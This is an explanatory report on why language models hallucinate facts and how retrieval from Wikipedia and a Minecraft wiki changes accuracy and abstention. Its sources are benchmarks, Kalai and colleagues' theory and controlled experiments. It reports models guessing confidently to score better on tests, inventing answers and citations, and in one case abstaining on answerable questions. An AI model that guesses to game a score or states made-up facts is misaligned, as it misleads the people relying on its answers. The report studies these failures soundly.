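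Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but it knows less, or at least answers less, than the models with the top three net scores. Those scores are 67, 65 and 64, all from versions of Fable 5.2, and a model with a 4% hallucination rate would have to answer no more than about 66% of the questions correctly to score below them. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

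When Fable answered a question outright, it was wrong about 13% of the time (about 12 of every 91 answers), so its 57% hallucination rate overstates how often an ordinary user would get a false answer. But the share of false answers rises when a model knows less about the subject. If a model knew the answers to only 20 of 100 questions about an obscure game, at Fable's hallucination rate it would get another 46 wrong, and most of its answers would be false. At Carbon's rate it would get about 3 wrong.

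Those figures are not reliable predictions, because the hallucination rate can change with the subject. In *Head-to-Tail*, GPT-4's rate, calculated the same way, fell from 39% for popular subjects to 20% for rare ones, while Llama 2's rose from 36% to 41%. For Minecraft, the accuracy that Thakur and colleagues measured directly is a better guide.

A newer version of a model can also guess more. On the older edition of the test, Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy than Fable 5 (67.2% versus 65.4%) but a higher hallucination rate (72.6% versus 63.6%), according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Per 100 questions, it gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so its accuracy improved but its net score did not change.

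These scores are for products, which may use more than one model. The label "Default Fallback" on Fable's result means that a different model can answer instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported when Fable 5 was released that another model had answered 9% of the questions. Memorising the published questions doesn't seem to have inflated the results, since scores on public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points across 86 models.

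### Facts that appear once in the training text

Kalai and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why models produce false statements. It concerns the *base model*, the model after the main stage of training on text and before developers turn it into a chat assistant.

Anyone can use a language model to judge statements by calling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice this judge's error rate on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors. If nothing in the training text helps tell a correct birthday from an incorrect one, the judge will do badly, and the model will write wrong birthdays.

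As a rule of thumb, a base model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern should be at least about as large as the share of training statements whose fact appears only once.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements about game items, and 200 of them (20%) give a fact that appears nowhere else in the text. Then there is about a 20% chance that the next statement from the same source will also give a fact that hasn't come up before. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating how much a sample has missed. If players ask about facts in the same proportions, about 20% of their questions will concern facts that weren't in the training text. The model has to guess the answers, and when there are many possible answers, nearly every guess is wrong.

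The expected errors are therefore about facts missing from the text. Even if the model memorised all 200 once-seen facts perfectly, the estimate would stay the same, because those facts only indicate how much else is missing.

In the theorem, the 1,000 is the number of training statements, including repeats. If the text instead contained 1,000 different facts, with 200 stated once and 800 stated five times each, it would have 4,200 statements, and the share would be 200/4,200, or less than 5%.

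The full result is more cautious than the rule of thumb. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the once-seen share, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and *N* is the number of training statements. With *N* = 1,000, the third term is about 2.4, or 240%, so the theorem guarantees nothing at all in the example. With a million statements the term shrinks to 0.12, and with 100 million to about 0.015. The second term is tiny for birthdays, which have 364 wrong answers. If an armour value has only 20 plausible wrong answers, it takes another 0.10 off the guarantee.

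The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration, meaning how far the model's probabilities are from reality. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training on text makes *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. The result doesn't make hallucination inevitable in chat models, because later training can break the calibration. A system that answered from a fixed list of facts and otherwise said "I don't know" would make no errors.

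The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, with one way to write it. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that people ask questions in the same proportions as the text covers them. Game facts only partly fit these assumptions. Designers usually give better materials higher armour values, so a model trained on the values for iron and diamond can narrow its guess for copper. But wikis and guides contain mistakes, and players may ask about exactly the things that few pages explain, both of which would raise the error rate.

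BLOOM's results suggest that real models can do much worse than this minimum. BLOOM missed about three-quarters of the questions for which about ten training documents mentioned both names. Even if only three or four of those documents stated the answer, a model that retained every fact in its training text would have answered correctly. BLOOM's errors came partly from failing to learn facts that were in that text, and the once-seen share doesn't count such failures.

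### Why guessing pays on most tests

A chat model could avoid many of these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model that picks one of 20 equally likely armour values will be right 5% of the time, so guessing earns an average of 0.05 points, while "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave some, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a fairly good answer with errors in it.

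They propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is worthwhile when this is greater than 0. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*, so the model should answer only if its confidence is above the threshold.

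For *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds.) At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. Ordinary grading corresponds to *t* = 0, where a wrong guess loses no points.

AA-Omniscience's net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which makes *t* = 0.5. That may be too lenient for some purposes. With a penalty of 3 points, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43. A model with 50% accuracy and Carbon's hallucination rate of 4% would give 2 wrong answers in 100 and beat it with a score of 50 − 3 × 2 = 44. The choice of penalty can change which model ranks first, so Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the prompt, where a model can adapt to it.

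They also want the penalties in the main tests that developers compete on, since a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore. This has begun to happen. AA-Omniscience is one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' overall index, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search fails to find the armour value, a model graded only on right answers still scores higher by guessing than by saying the page wasn't there.

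### Signals of familiarity

To abstain below a threshold, a model needs some estimate of whether it knows the answer. Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, help predict whether its answer will be correct. The familiarity of a name could be one such signal, which is consistent with how newer models behave. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 78 of the 100 invented subjects, so something distinguished most of them from real ones. But a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, it named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title, instead of Stuart Woods. It also said that the computer scientist Josef Kittler took his PhD at the University of Surrey, where he has long worked, instead of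 Cambridge. The model seems to have offered a true association in place of the fact, though outputs alone can't prove that this happened inside the model. If it did, games would be a difficult case, because "horse armour" is familiar to a model that has never seen the copper version.

### Objections to the theory

The mathematics depends on what counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, published by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in 2024, has "no *semantic* notion of truth". The earlier version treats any statement that the source of the training text could produce as a fact, so by that definition a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated something true that Wikipedia doesn't contain. It also covered only text that a model produces without being asked a question.

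The 2025 paper addresses much of this by adding questions and "I don't know" responses, and by allowing errors to be plausible falsehoods. It still assumes that every answer is either right or wrong given the question alone. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out questions whose meaning depends on something unstated. For example, what the thirsty guard in *Pokémon* wants depends on whether the player has the original or a remake. A model can learn both answers from accurate text and still give the player the wrong one, and the once-seen share doesn't account for that kind of error.

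It also doesn't cover errors that have little to do with missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues attribute this kind of error to a separate cause, a model that handles the task badly, and blame the way models break words into tokens. This supports what Totilo's readers suspected about ChatGPT and the list of Nintendo titles.

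The argument about grading has a different weakness. The algebra proves that a model trying to maximise its score should guess, but not that test scores made today's models guess. Kalai and colleagues don't report testing this by training the same model under both kinds of grading. Raters' preference for confident answers could produce the same behaviour even if every public test penalised errors. The gap between Fable's 57% and Carbon's 4% makes it unlikely that current technology forces models to guess this often, but the two models differ in too many ways to identify the cause from this gap.

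## Controlled experiments with retrieval from Wikipedia and other reference collections

If a model abstains when a player asks for an armour value, it avoids misleading them but leaves the question unanswered. To measure how often a reference collection supplies the missing fact, researchers ask the same model the same questions with and without retrieved passages. Most of these experiments use Wikipedia, partly because Wikidata makes it easy to generate thousands of questions about topics Wikipedia covers.

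### Rare and popular subjects in PopQA

For *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, by putting facts from Wikidata into 16 templates, such as "In what city was [person] born?" They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. They tested ten models, the strongest of which was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. With retrieval, the model received only the top-ranked paragraph from a search of a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

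With embedding search, GPT-3's results were:

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

GPT-3 got 34% of the answers right from memory and 41% right with retrieval. The retrieved paragraph corrected 17% of the answers but turned another 10% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 7 points.

Whether retrieval helped or hurt depended mostly on whether the search found a paragraph containing the right answer. The paragraph contained it in 88% of the cases where retrieval corrected GPT-3's answer, but in only 14% of the cases where retrieval made a correct answer wrong. Among the questions that GPT-3 got wrong both with and without retrieval, only 11% of the paragraphs contained the answer, so improving the search could help far more than improving how the model reads the paragraphs.

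Retrieval helped most with rarely viewed subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-3 got 19% right from memory. GPT-Neo, a much weaker model with 2.7 billion weights, scored higher than that when it was given retrieved paragraphs. Without retrieval, versions of GPT-Neo with 6 billion and 20 billion weights scored 15% and 16%, so size alone did little for these questions.

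GPT-3 answered questions about popular subjects as well or better without retrieval. For example, it correctly identified Michael Shelley as a singer-songwriter without retrieval, but not when the search returned a paragraph about a mathematician of the same name. A paragraph about the wrong subject could also lead to a correct answer by luck. One question asked which country Pierre is in, referring to the city in South Dakota. GPT-3 answered France without retrieval and the United States when given a paragraph about a basketball player called Pierre.

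### Retrieving only below a threshold

Since memory worked better for popular subjects and retrieval for rare ones, Mallen and colleagues tried retrieving only when a subject's page views were below a threshold. An invented example shows how the rule works. Suppose a model answers 400 questions about who directed a film, 100 from each band of popularity:

| Monthly page views | Right from memory | Right with a paragraph |
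|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 10 | 40 |
| 100 to 999 | 20 | 42 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 45 | 48 |
| 10,000 or more | 75 | 60 |

The system answers 150 questions correctly (37.5%) from memory alone and 190 (47.5%) when it retrieves every time. With a threshold of 10,000 views, it retrieves for the first three bands and uses memory for the last, giving 40 + 42 + 48 + 75 = 205 correct answers, or about 51%. A threshold of 1,000 gives 202.

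The researchers used three-quarters of PopQA to choose a separate threshold for each template, then tested the thresholds on the rest. The best system got 46.5% right, 5.3 points more than any system without a threshold. Unlike the system in the example, it had GPT-3 write its own background passage for popular subjects and then answer from that passage.

A rule that always chose correctly between the model's memory and the retrieved paragraph would have reached 24 + 10 + 17 = 51%. A rule based on page views can't achieve that, because page views don't show whether the search found the right Michael Shelley or whether a fact has changed. If many people viewed the page on copper trapdoors, for example, the rule would rely on the model's memory of the recipe, which might date from before version 1.21.9.

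*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five models with and without the option to search. Given the option, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90% to 92% of questions outside their knowledge and only 1% of those inside it. With search, both correctly answered 83% of the questions outside their knowledge. Without it, the five models correctly answered 19% to 39% of these questions and often abstained on the rest. Mistral Small and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained little or nothing from having search available.

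However, the choice was unusually clear-cut. Every model could answer at least 98.5% of the inside questions from memory, so the test provides little evidence about facts that a model half remembers.

Searching also doesn't guarantee that a model will find the answer. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested three models on writing the bibliographic details of scientific papers. For recent papers, all three models searched more than 97% of the time, yet accuracy was only 65%. GPT-5 skipped the search for 12.2% of popular papers, apparently without losing much accuracy. In the 49 entries it wrote from memory, nearly all for popular papers, 85.1% of the details were right.

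### Checking every claim against Wikipedia

PopQA's models could read a paragraph and still write something it didn't support. Semnani, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *WikiChat*, tried to prevent this by checking each claim before the user saw it. Their system prepares a reply in seven steps:

1. The model writes a search query and notes whether the user needs information that is recent or from a particular year. A search returns three passages from Wikipedia.
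2. The model extracts the relevant parts as bullet points.
3. Separately, the model answers the user from memory.
4. It splits that answer into individual claims, and a search finds two passages for each.
5. It labels each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. Only supported claims survive.
6. It drafts a reply from the surviving claims and the bullet points.
7. It criticises the draft for relevance, naturalness, repetition and errors about time, then revises it.

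If the first five steps leave nothing, the reply is a version of "Sorry, I'm not sure."

The researchers compared WikiChat, running on GPT-4, with GPT-4 alone. Another copy of GPT-4 played the user and discussed 20 common, 20 rare and 20 recent subjects with each system. The common subjects had the most-viewed Wikipedia articles, the rare ones had articles with fewer than 1,000 views, and the recent ones came from articles edited heavily in early 2023, after GPT-4's training data ended.

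| Subjects | GPT-4 alone: claims supported | WikiChat: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 94.9% | 98.8% |
| Rare | 56.0% | 94.6% |
| Recent | 47.5% | 98.5% |

GPT-4 split the replies into claims, a search collected evidence, and three crowdworkers judged each of the 5,974 claims from all the systems in the study. When the crowdworkers found too little evidence, the researchers checked the rest of Wikipedia themselves.

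WikiChat made an average of 3.6 claims per reply, against 2.5 for GPT-4, so it didn't get these scores by making fewer claims. But a claim counted as supported only if Wikipedia supported it, and WikiChat used Wikipedia to remove claims from its own replies. The scores therefore measure grounding in Wikipedia rather than truth. A true claim that Wikipedia lacks would count against GPT-4, and a false claim that Wikipedia contains would count in favour of either system.

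The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking claims and how much from retrieving passages. Atlas, an earlier retrieval system without WikiChat's claim-by-claim check, scored 86.5% on rare subjects. Atlas used a different model and made only 1.4 claims per reply, so the two systems aren't directly comparable, but its score suggests that retrieval alone could account for much of the gain. About 27% of the claims in WikiChat's final replies came from the model's own checked answers, and the rest came from the first search.

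In a second test, 40 people each chatted with one of the two systems about a recent subject of their choice. Wikipedia supported 97.9% of WikiChat's claims and 42.9% of GPT-4's. The participants' ratings were much closer, at 3.8 out of 5 for WikiChat and 3.4 for GPT-4. Some of the people who praised GPT-4 had received false statements without noticing. Six people complained that WikiChat hadn't answered some of their requests directly, and Semnani and colleagues found that Wikipedia didn't contain the information requested.

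In 2023, a reply with all this checking took about 27 seconds, compared with 6 for GPT-4, and cost about 20 cents per claim, compared with less than one cent.

### Search on and off in newer models

Newer models contain far more knowledge than GPT-4 did, which leaves less for retrieval to correct. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares several models with web browsing on and off. In biographies of notable people, OpenAI found that the reasoning version of GPT-5 got 3.7% of its claims wrong without browsing and 1.0% with it. For o3, the model it replaced, the error rate fell from 24.2% to 5.7%. On general concepts, which the web covers thoroughly, GPT-5's error rate only fell from 1.1% to 0.7%. OpenAI graded the claims using o3 with browsing, which was also one of the tested models.

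Short questions with obscure answers left more room for improvement. On SimpleQA, a widely used set of such questions, the same version of GPT-5 got 55% right without the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% for it with search. The set-ups may have differed slightly, but the gap is too big for that to matter much. About 3% of the answers in the test's key may be wrong, so there is little left to gain.

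Fan and colleagues wanted a harder test. They had models discuss law, research, medicine and programming over three turns and cite sources for what they wrote. A judging model then opened the sources. In the first three subjects, a claim failed if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. In programming, a whole reply failed if it used an invented software package or function. The failure rates, in percent, were:

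| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5: no search | Claude Opus 4.5: search | GPT-5.2 Thinking: no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Opus's average failure rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. Each model did 2 or 3 points worse with search in one subject, which could be chance.

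On research questions, search cut the share of Opus's claims with a non-existent or incorrect source from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. But even with search, the source didn't support what the model had written in 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. One reason is that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, so they may have had only a summary. A player could run into the same problem if an assistant finds the right wiki page but reads only the snippet in the search results.

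These rates count ungrounded claims, so some failures may have been true statements with a bad citation. The judge also made mistakes. In a sample of about 120 claims, its decisions about whether a source supported a claim matched people's decisions 87.9% of the time.

Google's FACTS suite scores 15 models on both memory and search, but the two tests ask different questions, so the difference between a model's scores doesn't measure the gain from search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on the memory test and 73.2% on the search test, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%.

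To build the search test, Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without search, so it scored zero on the rest. With search, it answered 60.0% of them correctly. This rough comparison exaggerates the benefit of search, because the filter also removed any questions that the model knew from memory but might have got wrong with search, and the model would probably have answered a few of the remaining questions correctly on a second attempt from memory.

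One direct comparison tested older Gemini models with and without search on questions that take two steps. For example, one question asks for the month in which European regulators granted a special status to a drug identified only by its database number, so the system has to find the drug's name before it can look up the date. The models got 30% of such questions right without search and only 38% with it.

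In *WildSEEK* (2026), search made no meaningful difference to factual accuracy overall across GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only Gemini improved significantly, by 0.049. This is mostly consistent with the other results, because SimpleQA and FACTS deliberately test facts that models often get wrong. When a model already answers accurately on a subject, search has few errors to remove, as GPT-5's results on general concepts show.

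None of these comparisons includes Claude Fable 5.2, which may need search less often than its predecessors.

### Why rare names are hard to retrieve

The facts that models are least likely to know can also be the hardest to retrieve. On PopQA, embedding search led to more right answers overall, but keyword search did better for the least popular subjects.

Embedding search can retrieve the wrong page for a rare name, likely because the embedding model also learned from text and may place names that were rare in that text near names that merely look similar. When Mallen and colleagues asked where Zijah Sokolović was born, the embedding search returned a paragraph about a doctor named Ali Sokol. GPT-3 had correctly answered Sarajevo from memory, but changed its answer to Orahovac, the doctor's birthplace. A keyword search treats "Sokol" and "Sokolović" as different words.

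Embedding search sometimes handles names better than keyword search, though. *Think Before You Link* (2026) had models work out which Wikipedia entry a name in a text refers to, in several languages. Embedding search found the right entry on the first attempt in 25% to 40% of cases, against 6% to 15% for keyword search. Keyword search may do worse because a name and its entry can share few words when they are in different languages. A player who asks in Spanish about an item on an English wiki could have the same problem.

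Rare facts are also harder to retrieve because fewer pages state them. Suppose a search has a 40% chance of finding any particular page that states a fact. If only one page states it, the search fails 60% of the time. If five pages do, and the chances are independent, the search misses all of them only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a badly worded question can miss every page, but a famous fact is still easier to find.

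### Measuring and repairing blind spots

Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, measured how often embedding searches miss things they should find. They took a random sample of Wikidata entries that have a Wikipedia page and looked up related entries for each one. A Romanesque church, for example, is linked to Romanesque architecture. In that case, they used the opening paragraph about the architecture as the query and the one about the church as the target.

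The search ranked the target among 799 paragraphs about things that Wikidata doesn't link directly to the query. A target in the top 50 counted as a hit. The *Retrieval Probability Score* is the share of an entry's queries that produce a hit, so a church with five related entries and one hit scores 0.2.

Contriever, the embedding search that PopQA used, averaged about 0.11, not far above the roughly 0.06 (50/800) expected from picking 50 of the 800 paragraphs at random. Newer searches did better, but all eight regularly missed certain clusters of entries, which the researchers call blind spots.

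The test is closer to the case of a player who describes an item without knowing its name, so Contriever's score doesn't mean that it would miss 89% of players' questions. The query about architecture needn't mention the church, whereas someone asking about copper horse armour usually types the name. The test also doesn't show that blind spots are especially common among rare names, because the researchers looked at where an entry sits among the embeddings, not at how well known it is. PopQA provides better evidence about rarity.

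An entry's embedding predicted its score fairly well, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78, so the researchers could look for likely blind spots before anyone asked a question. Their repair method, ARGUS, picks out the names in each document and predicts their scores. For every name with a predicted score below 0.3, it uses keyword search to find two opening paragraphs from Wikipedia. It then either adds copies of the document with those paragraphs attached or has a language model write one new version with short explanations after those names. The original stays in the collection.

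ARGUS improved the ranking of relevant documents on three sets of difficult search problems. Rankings were scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores when relevant documents came nearer the top. The average gain was 3.4 points for the top five results and 4.5 for the top ten. Results varied widely even within one set, where the search model BGE-M3 rose from 21.1 to 36.1 with attached paragraphs and Jina-v3 fell from 17.9 to 16.4 with rewritten documents.

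Adding text at random raised BGE-M3's score on three subjects only from 10.43 to 10.92, while ARGUS raised it to 13.93. It is less clear whether explaining only the low-scoring names works better than explaining every name, because Taghavi and colleagues give two different scores for explaining every name, 12.63 in one table and 13.31 in another. The second is close to ARGUS's 13.93.

The study measured only the search and didn't have a model answer any questions, so the effect on hallucinations is unknown. The fix also depends on a good description of each difficult name. For an obscure game item, the only good description may be on the wiki page that the search is failing to find.

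### How game wikis differ from Wikipedia

Every subject in PopQA and in WikiChat's simulated conversations had a Wikipedia page, but real questions are often about things that don't. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) sampled 500 names of people, places and other things from real ChatGPT conversations and found no Wikipedia page for 238 of them (48%). A game wiki could cover some of the missing subjects, but many game wikis have only a few regular editors, and an error can stay on a page until one of them notices it. The Wikipedia experiments mostly treat the collection as correct, so they don't show how much such errors matter.

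Game wikis also put many of their facts in tables and information boxes, which WikiChat left out of its copy of Wikipedia. Its passages were at most 120 words of running text. That works for a biography, but on a game wiki it would remove many of the armour values, prices and drop rates that players ask about.

Retrieval may help more or less with questions about games than with questions drawn from Wikipedia. Developers almost certainly train models on Wikipedia, so models start with an advantage on those questions. Without retrieval, they are probably less accurate about a small game, which leaves more errors for a wiki to correct. But retrieval can only correct them if the search finds the right page.

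Most of the test questions also have one short answer that doesn't change, such as a birthplace or the director of a film. Cheng and colleagues removed questions from the search test if any of their three raters expected the answer to change within five years. That rule would exclude most questions about a game that still receives updates.

WikiChat's test on recent subjects is the closest to asking about a game that has just changed. But the researchers chose articles that people had edited heavily between January and April 2023 and searched a copy of Wikipedia from 28 April, which already covered most of the events in question.

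## Controlled experiments with retrieval from game wikis

Thakur and colleagues asked 27 models 1,000 questions about Minecraft, with and without a copy of the game's wiki. Their benchmark is the most direct evidence on whether a wiki corrects a model's mistakes about a game.

### How the researchers wrote the questions

The copy of the wiki dates from 31 March 2025, and 700 of the questions ask about facts in it. The other 300 ask about facts from pages that editors created later, so the right response to those is abstention. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 122B wrote both kinds in the same way:

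1. It read three random chunks of the old copy and described a situation a player might be in, such as taming a horse on the plains.
2. An embedding search found the chunks closest to that description, and a program picked one of the top five at random. The search covered the old copy for an answerable question and the later pages for an unanswerable one.
3. Qwen listed facts that this chunk stated and a set of comparison passages did not. The program picked one.
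4. Qwen wrote a question that the player might ask, with that fact as the answer.
5. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, checked the question against passages from the old copy. It rejected answerable questions if the passages lacked the answer, and unanswerable ones if they contained it.

The researchers also dropped questions with words such as "new" or "recently", which would have hinted that the subject was a late addition. They then read all the unanswerable questions themselves.

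The wiki gained 170 pages on new content between April 2025 and early September 2026, about six for every hundred in the copy. A 17-month-old copy would be further behind than this suggests, because Thakur and colleagues left out existing pages that had changed. Their test therefore covers mainly missing facts and few superseded ones.

Thirteen of the models can either answer directly or work through the problem first ("thinking"). Testing these models both ways brought the total to 40 configurations, and each one answered under three conditions. The first had no retrieval, and the second provided five chunks from one search. In the third, the model started with the same five chunks, assessed whether they were enough, and could run up to two more rounds of searches with follow-up questions.

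Three judging models scored each answer to an answerable question as 1 if it was right, 0.5 if it was partly right and 0 if it was wrong or an abstention. The average is the accuracy. Another model sorted the responses to unanswerable questions into abstentions, premise denials and attempted answers. The averages over the 40 configurations, in percent, were:

| | No retrieval | One round | Repeated rounds |
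|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3 | 68.5 | 69.3 |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6 | 97.3 | 97.9 |
| Unanswerable: abstained | 17.1 | 56.4 | 46.4 |
| Unanswerable: denied the premise | 32.4 | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| Unanswerable: answered anyway | 50.5 | 29.8 | 36.1 |

### Accuracy with the wiki

One round of retrieval nearly tripled accuracy, and every configuration improved by at least 22 points. GPT-3 gained only 7 points from Wikipedia on PopQA, but it started from a higher score, and the retrieved paragraph often didn't contain the answer.

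As on PopQA, a small model with the right pages could beat a much stronger one without them. Qwen3 4B, with 4 billion weights, scored 12.3% from memory and 60.1% with the wiki. Gemini 3 Flash had the best score from memory, 54.1%, and gained the least from retrieval, reaching 76.2%.

That pattern matters because the test left out the strongest commercial models. It included only small versions of GPT-5, only the Flash versions of Google's Gemini, and nothing from Anthropic. If the largest models score higher on Minecraft than Gemini 3 Flash does without the wiki, the wiki will probably add less to their scores.

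### Where the remaining points went

With one round of retrieval, the average score was still 31.5 points short of perfect. Abstentions account for about 3 of those points and failed searches for at most 9, since the five retrieved chunks included the right one for 91.0% of the answerable questions. The models lost the remaining points, close to 20, mostly on questions for which the right passage had been retrieved.

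Those 20 points could come from 20% of the answers being false or from 40% being incomplete, because an incomplete answer scores 0.5. The grading may also have been harsh on some answers. The judges took off half a point for missing details, but a model wrote the reference answers from whole wiki pages, so some of those details may not have been in the five chunks.

In other ways, the test favored retrieval. Gemma 4 31B kept an answerable question only if its own search had found the answer, and that search was stronger than the one the tested models used. It reranked its results, kept ten chunks instead of five, and searched once with the whole question and once without the opening scenario. This tended to remove questions whose answers were hard to find. The researchers also used the same embedding model to choose the subject of each question and to search for its answer, which may have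 made the right chunk easier to find.

Real players might describe an item badly, misspell its name or ask something that no page covers, so an assistant would probably score below 91.0% on their questions, even with the same wiki.

### When the copy lacks the page

A wiki copy can be accurate about everything it contains and still be out of date, because it lacks what the developers added to the game later. On questions about those additions, one round of retrieval more than tripled the rate of correct abstention. The increase was statistically significant in 38 of the 40 configurations. Even so, the models denied the premise or answered anyway in almost 44% of cases.

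Individual models varied widely around the average. Qwen3-Next abstained on 13.0% of the unanswerable questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, without thinking, abstained on 87.7%. But Gemini was also too cautious, attempting only 78.7% of the answerable questions. Gemma 4 31B did better overall, abstaining on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions without thinking and still attempting 95.7% of the answerable ones. From memory alone, it had abstained on 6.0% of the unanswerable questions.

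Pages without the answer help a model admit that it doesn't know, possibly because looking for a fact in five passages is easier than judging whether its memory of the fact is reliable. But the prompts also differed. The retrieval prompt told the model to decline by saying that "the provided context" lacked the answer, while the prompt without retrieval told it to say that it didn't know. Some models may be more likely to produce the first sentence. Separating the two explanations would require giving the models the same instructions with and without irrelevant passages.

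The researchers also checked whether any model had learned about the additions in training. Without retrieval, the highest score on the unanswerable questions was only 19.8%, from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. That model's published knowledge cut-off is June 2024, before any of the later pages existed, so its answers must have been guesses based on older rules of the game. A model might guess, for example, that copper tools accept the same enchantments as iron ones. Since no other model scored higher, there is no sign that the newer ones had memorised the pages.

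### More searching and better searching

Repeated rounds of retrieval raised accuracy by less than a point but cut correct abstention by ten points. The drop in correct abstention was significant in 30 of the 40 configurations.

One question was about the distinct archetypes of the Sulfur Cube, a creature added to Minecraft after the copy was made. It has twelve, depending on the block it absorbs. Without retrieval, GPT-OSS 120B gave three made-up archetypes, including a "Charged" one supposedly created by lightning. After one round of retrieval, it correctly abstained. After further rounds, it retrieved the page on the Magma Cube, an older creature, and answered that the Magma Cube was "sometimes called a 'Sulfur Cube'" and came in three sizes.

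Part of the problem may be the amount of text. The extra rounds can bring the total to 15 chunks, and a model with more passages about similar things has more chances to mistake one of them for the answer. Thakur and colleagues also tested 11 models with a single search that returned ten chunks. Correct abstention fell from 56.8% with five chunks to 51.7% with ten, and to 44.9% with repeated rounds. The rest of the drop could come from the chunks beyond ten, the follow-up searches or the instructions, which had the model judge whether its passages were sufficient but not whether it should answer at all.

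The extra rounds are worthwhile only if few questions concern things the copy lacks. If a right answer and a correct abstention count equally, the gain and the loss cancel out when about 7.4% of questions are unanswerable (0.926 × 0.8 ≈ 0.074 × 10). Above that share, one round is better. Players probably ask more about new content just after an update, so the share of questions that an old copy can't answer could easily exceed 7.4% then.

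Retrieving more than one chunk is still worthwhile. In a test of eight models, going from one chunk to five raised average accuracy from 54.7% to 70.4% but lowered correct abstention from 58.5% to 52.4%. Going to ten chunks raised accuracy only to 72.2% and lowered correct abstention to 49.9%.

The researchers also compared six ways of searching, using 12 models and five chunks each time. *Query rewriting* means having a model turn the player's message into several short searches, in this case three. The averages, in percent, were:

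| Search | Accuracy | Correct abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 65.7 | 59.4 |
| Embedding | 70.6 | 52.2 |
| Both (the default) | 70.1 | 54.7 |
| Both, with rewriting | 69.4 | 52.5 |
| Both, with reranking | 71.5 | 52.5 |
| Both, with rewriting and reranking | 71.4 | 49.8 |

Keyword search gave the lowest accuracy and the most abstention. Better searches may reduce abstention by returning passages that look more like an answer even when there isn't one, such as the armour values of every material except copper. The differences are small, and only 3 of the 60 single-model comparisons with the default were significant. The evidence is somewhat stronger for rewriting with reranking, which lowered abstention for all 12 models. Rewriting didn't improve accuracy here, so a developer with this wiki could leave it out.

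The opening scenarios also made abstention harder. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned at least one of the chunks the scenario was based on, which was relevant to the player's situation but not to the question. Removing the scenarios for ten models raised correct abstention from 50.9% to 57.4%. Players who explain what they are doing before they ask may therefore get more invented answers.

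### Larger models, newer models and thinking

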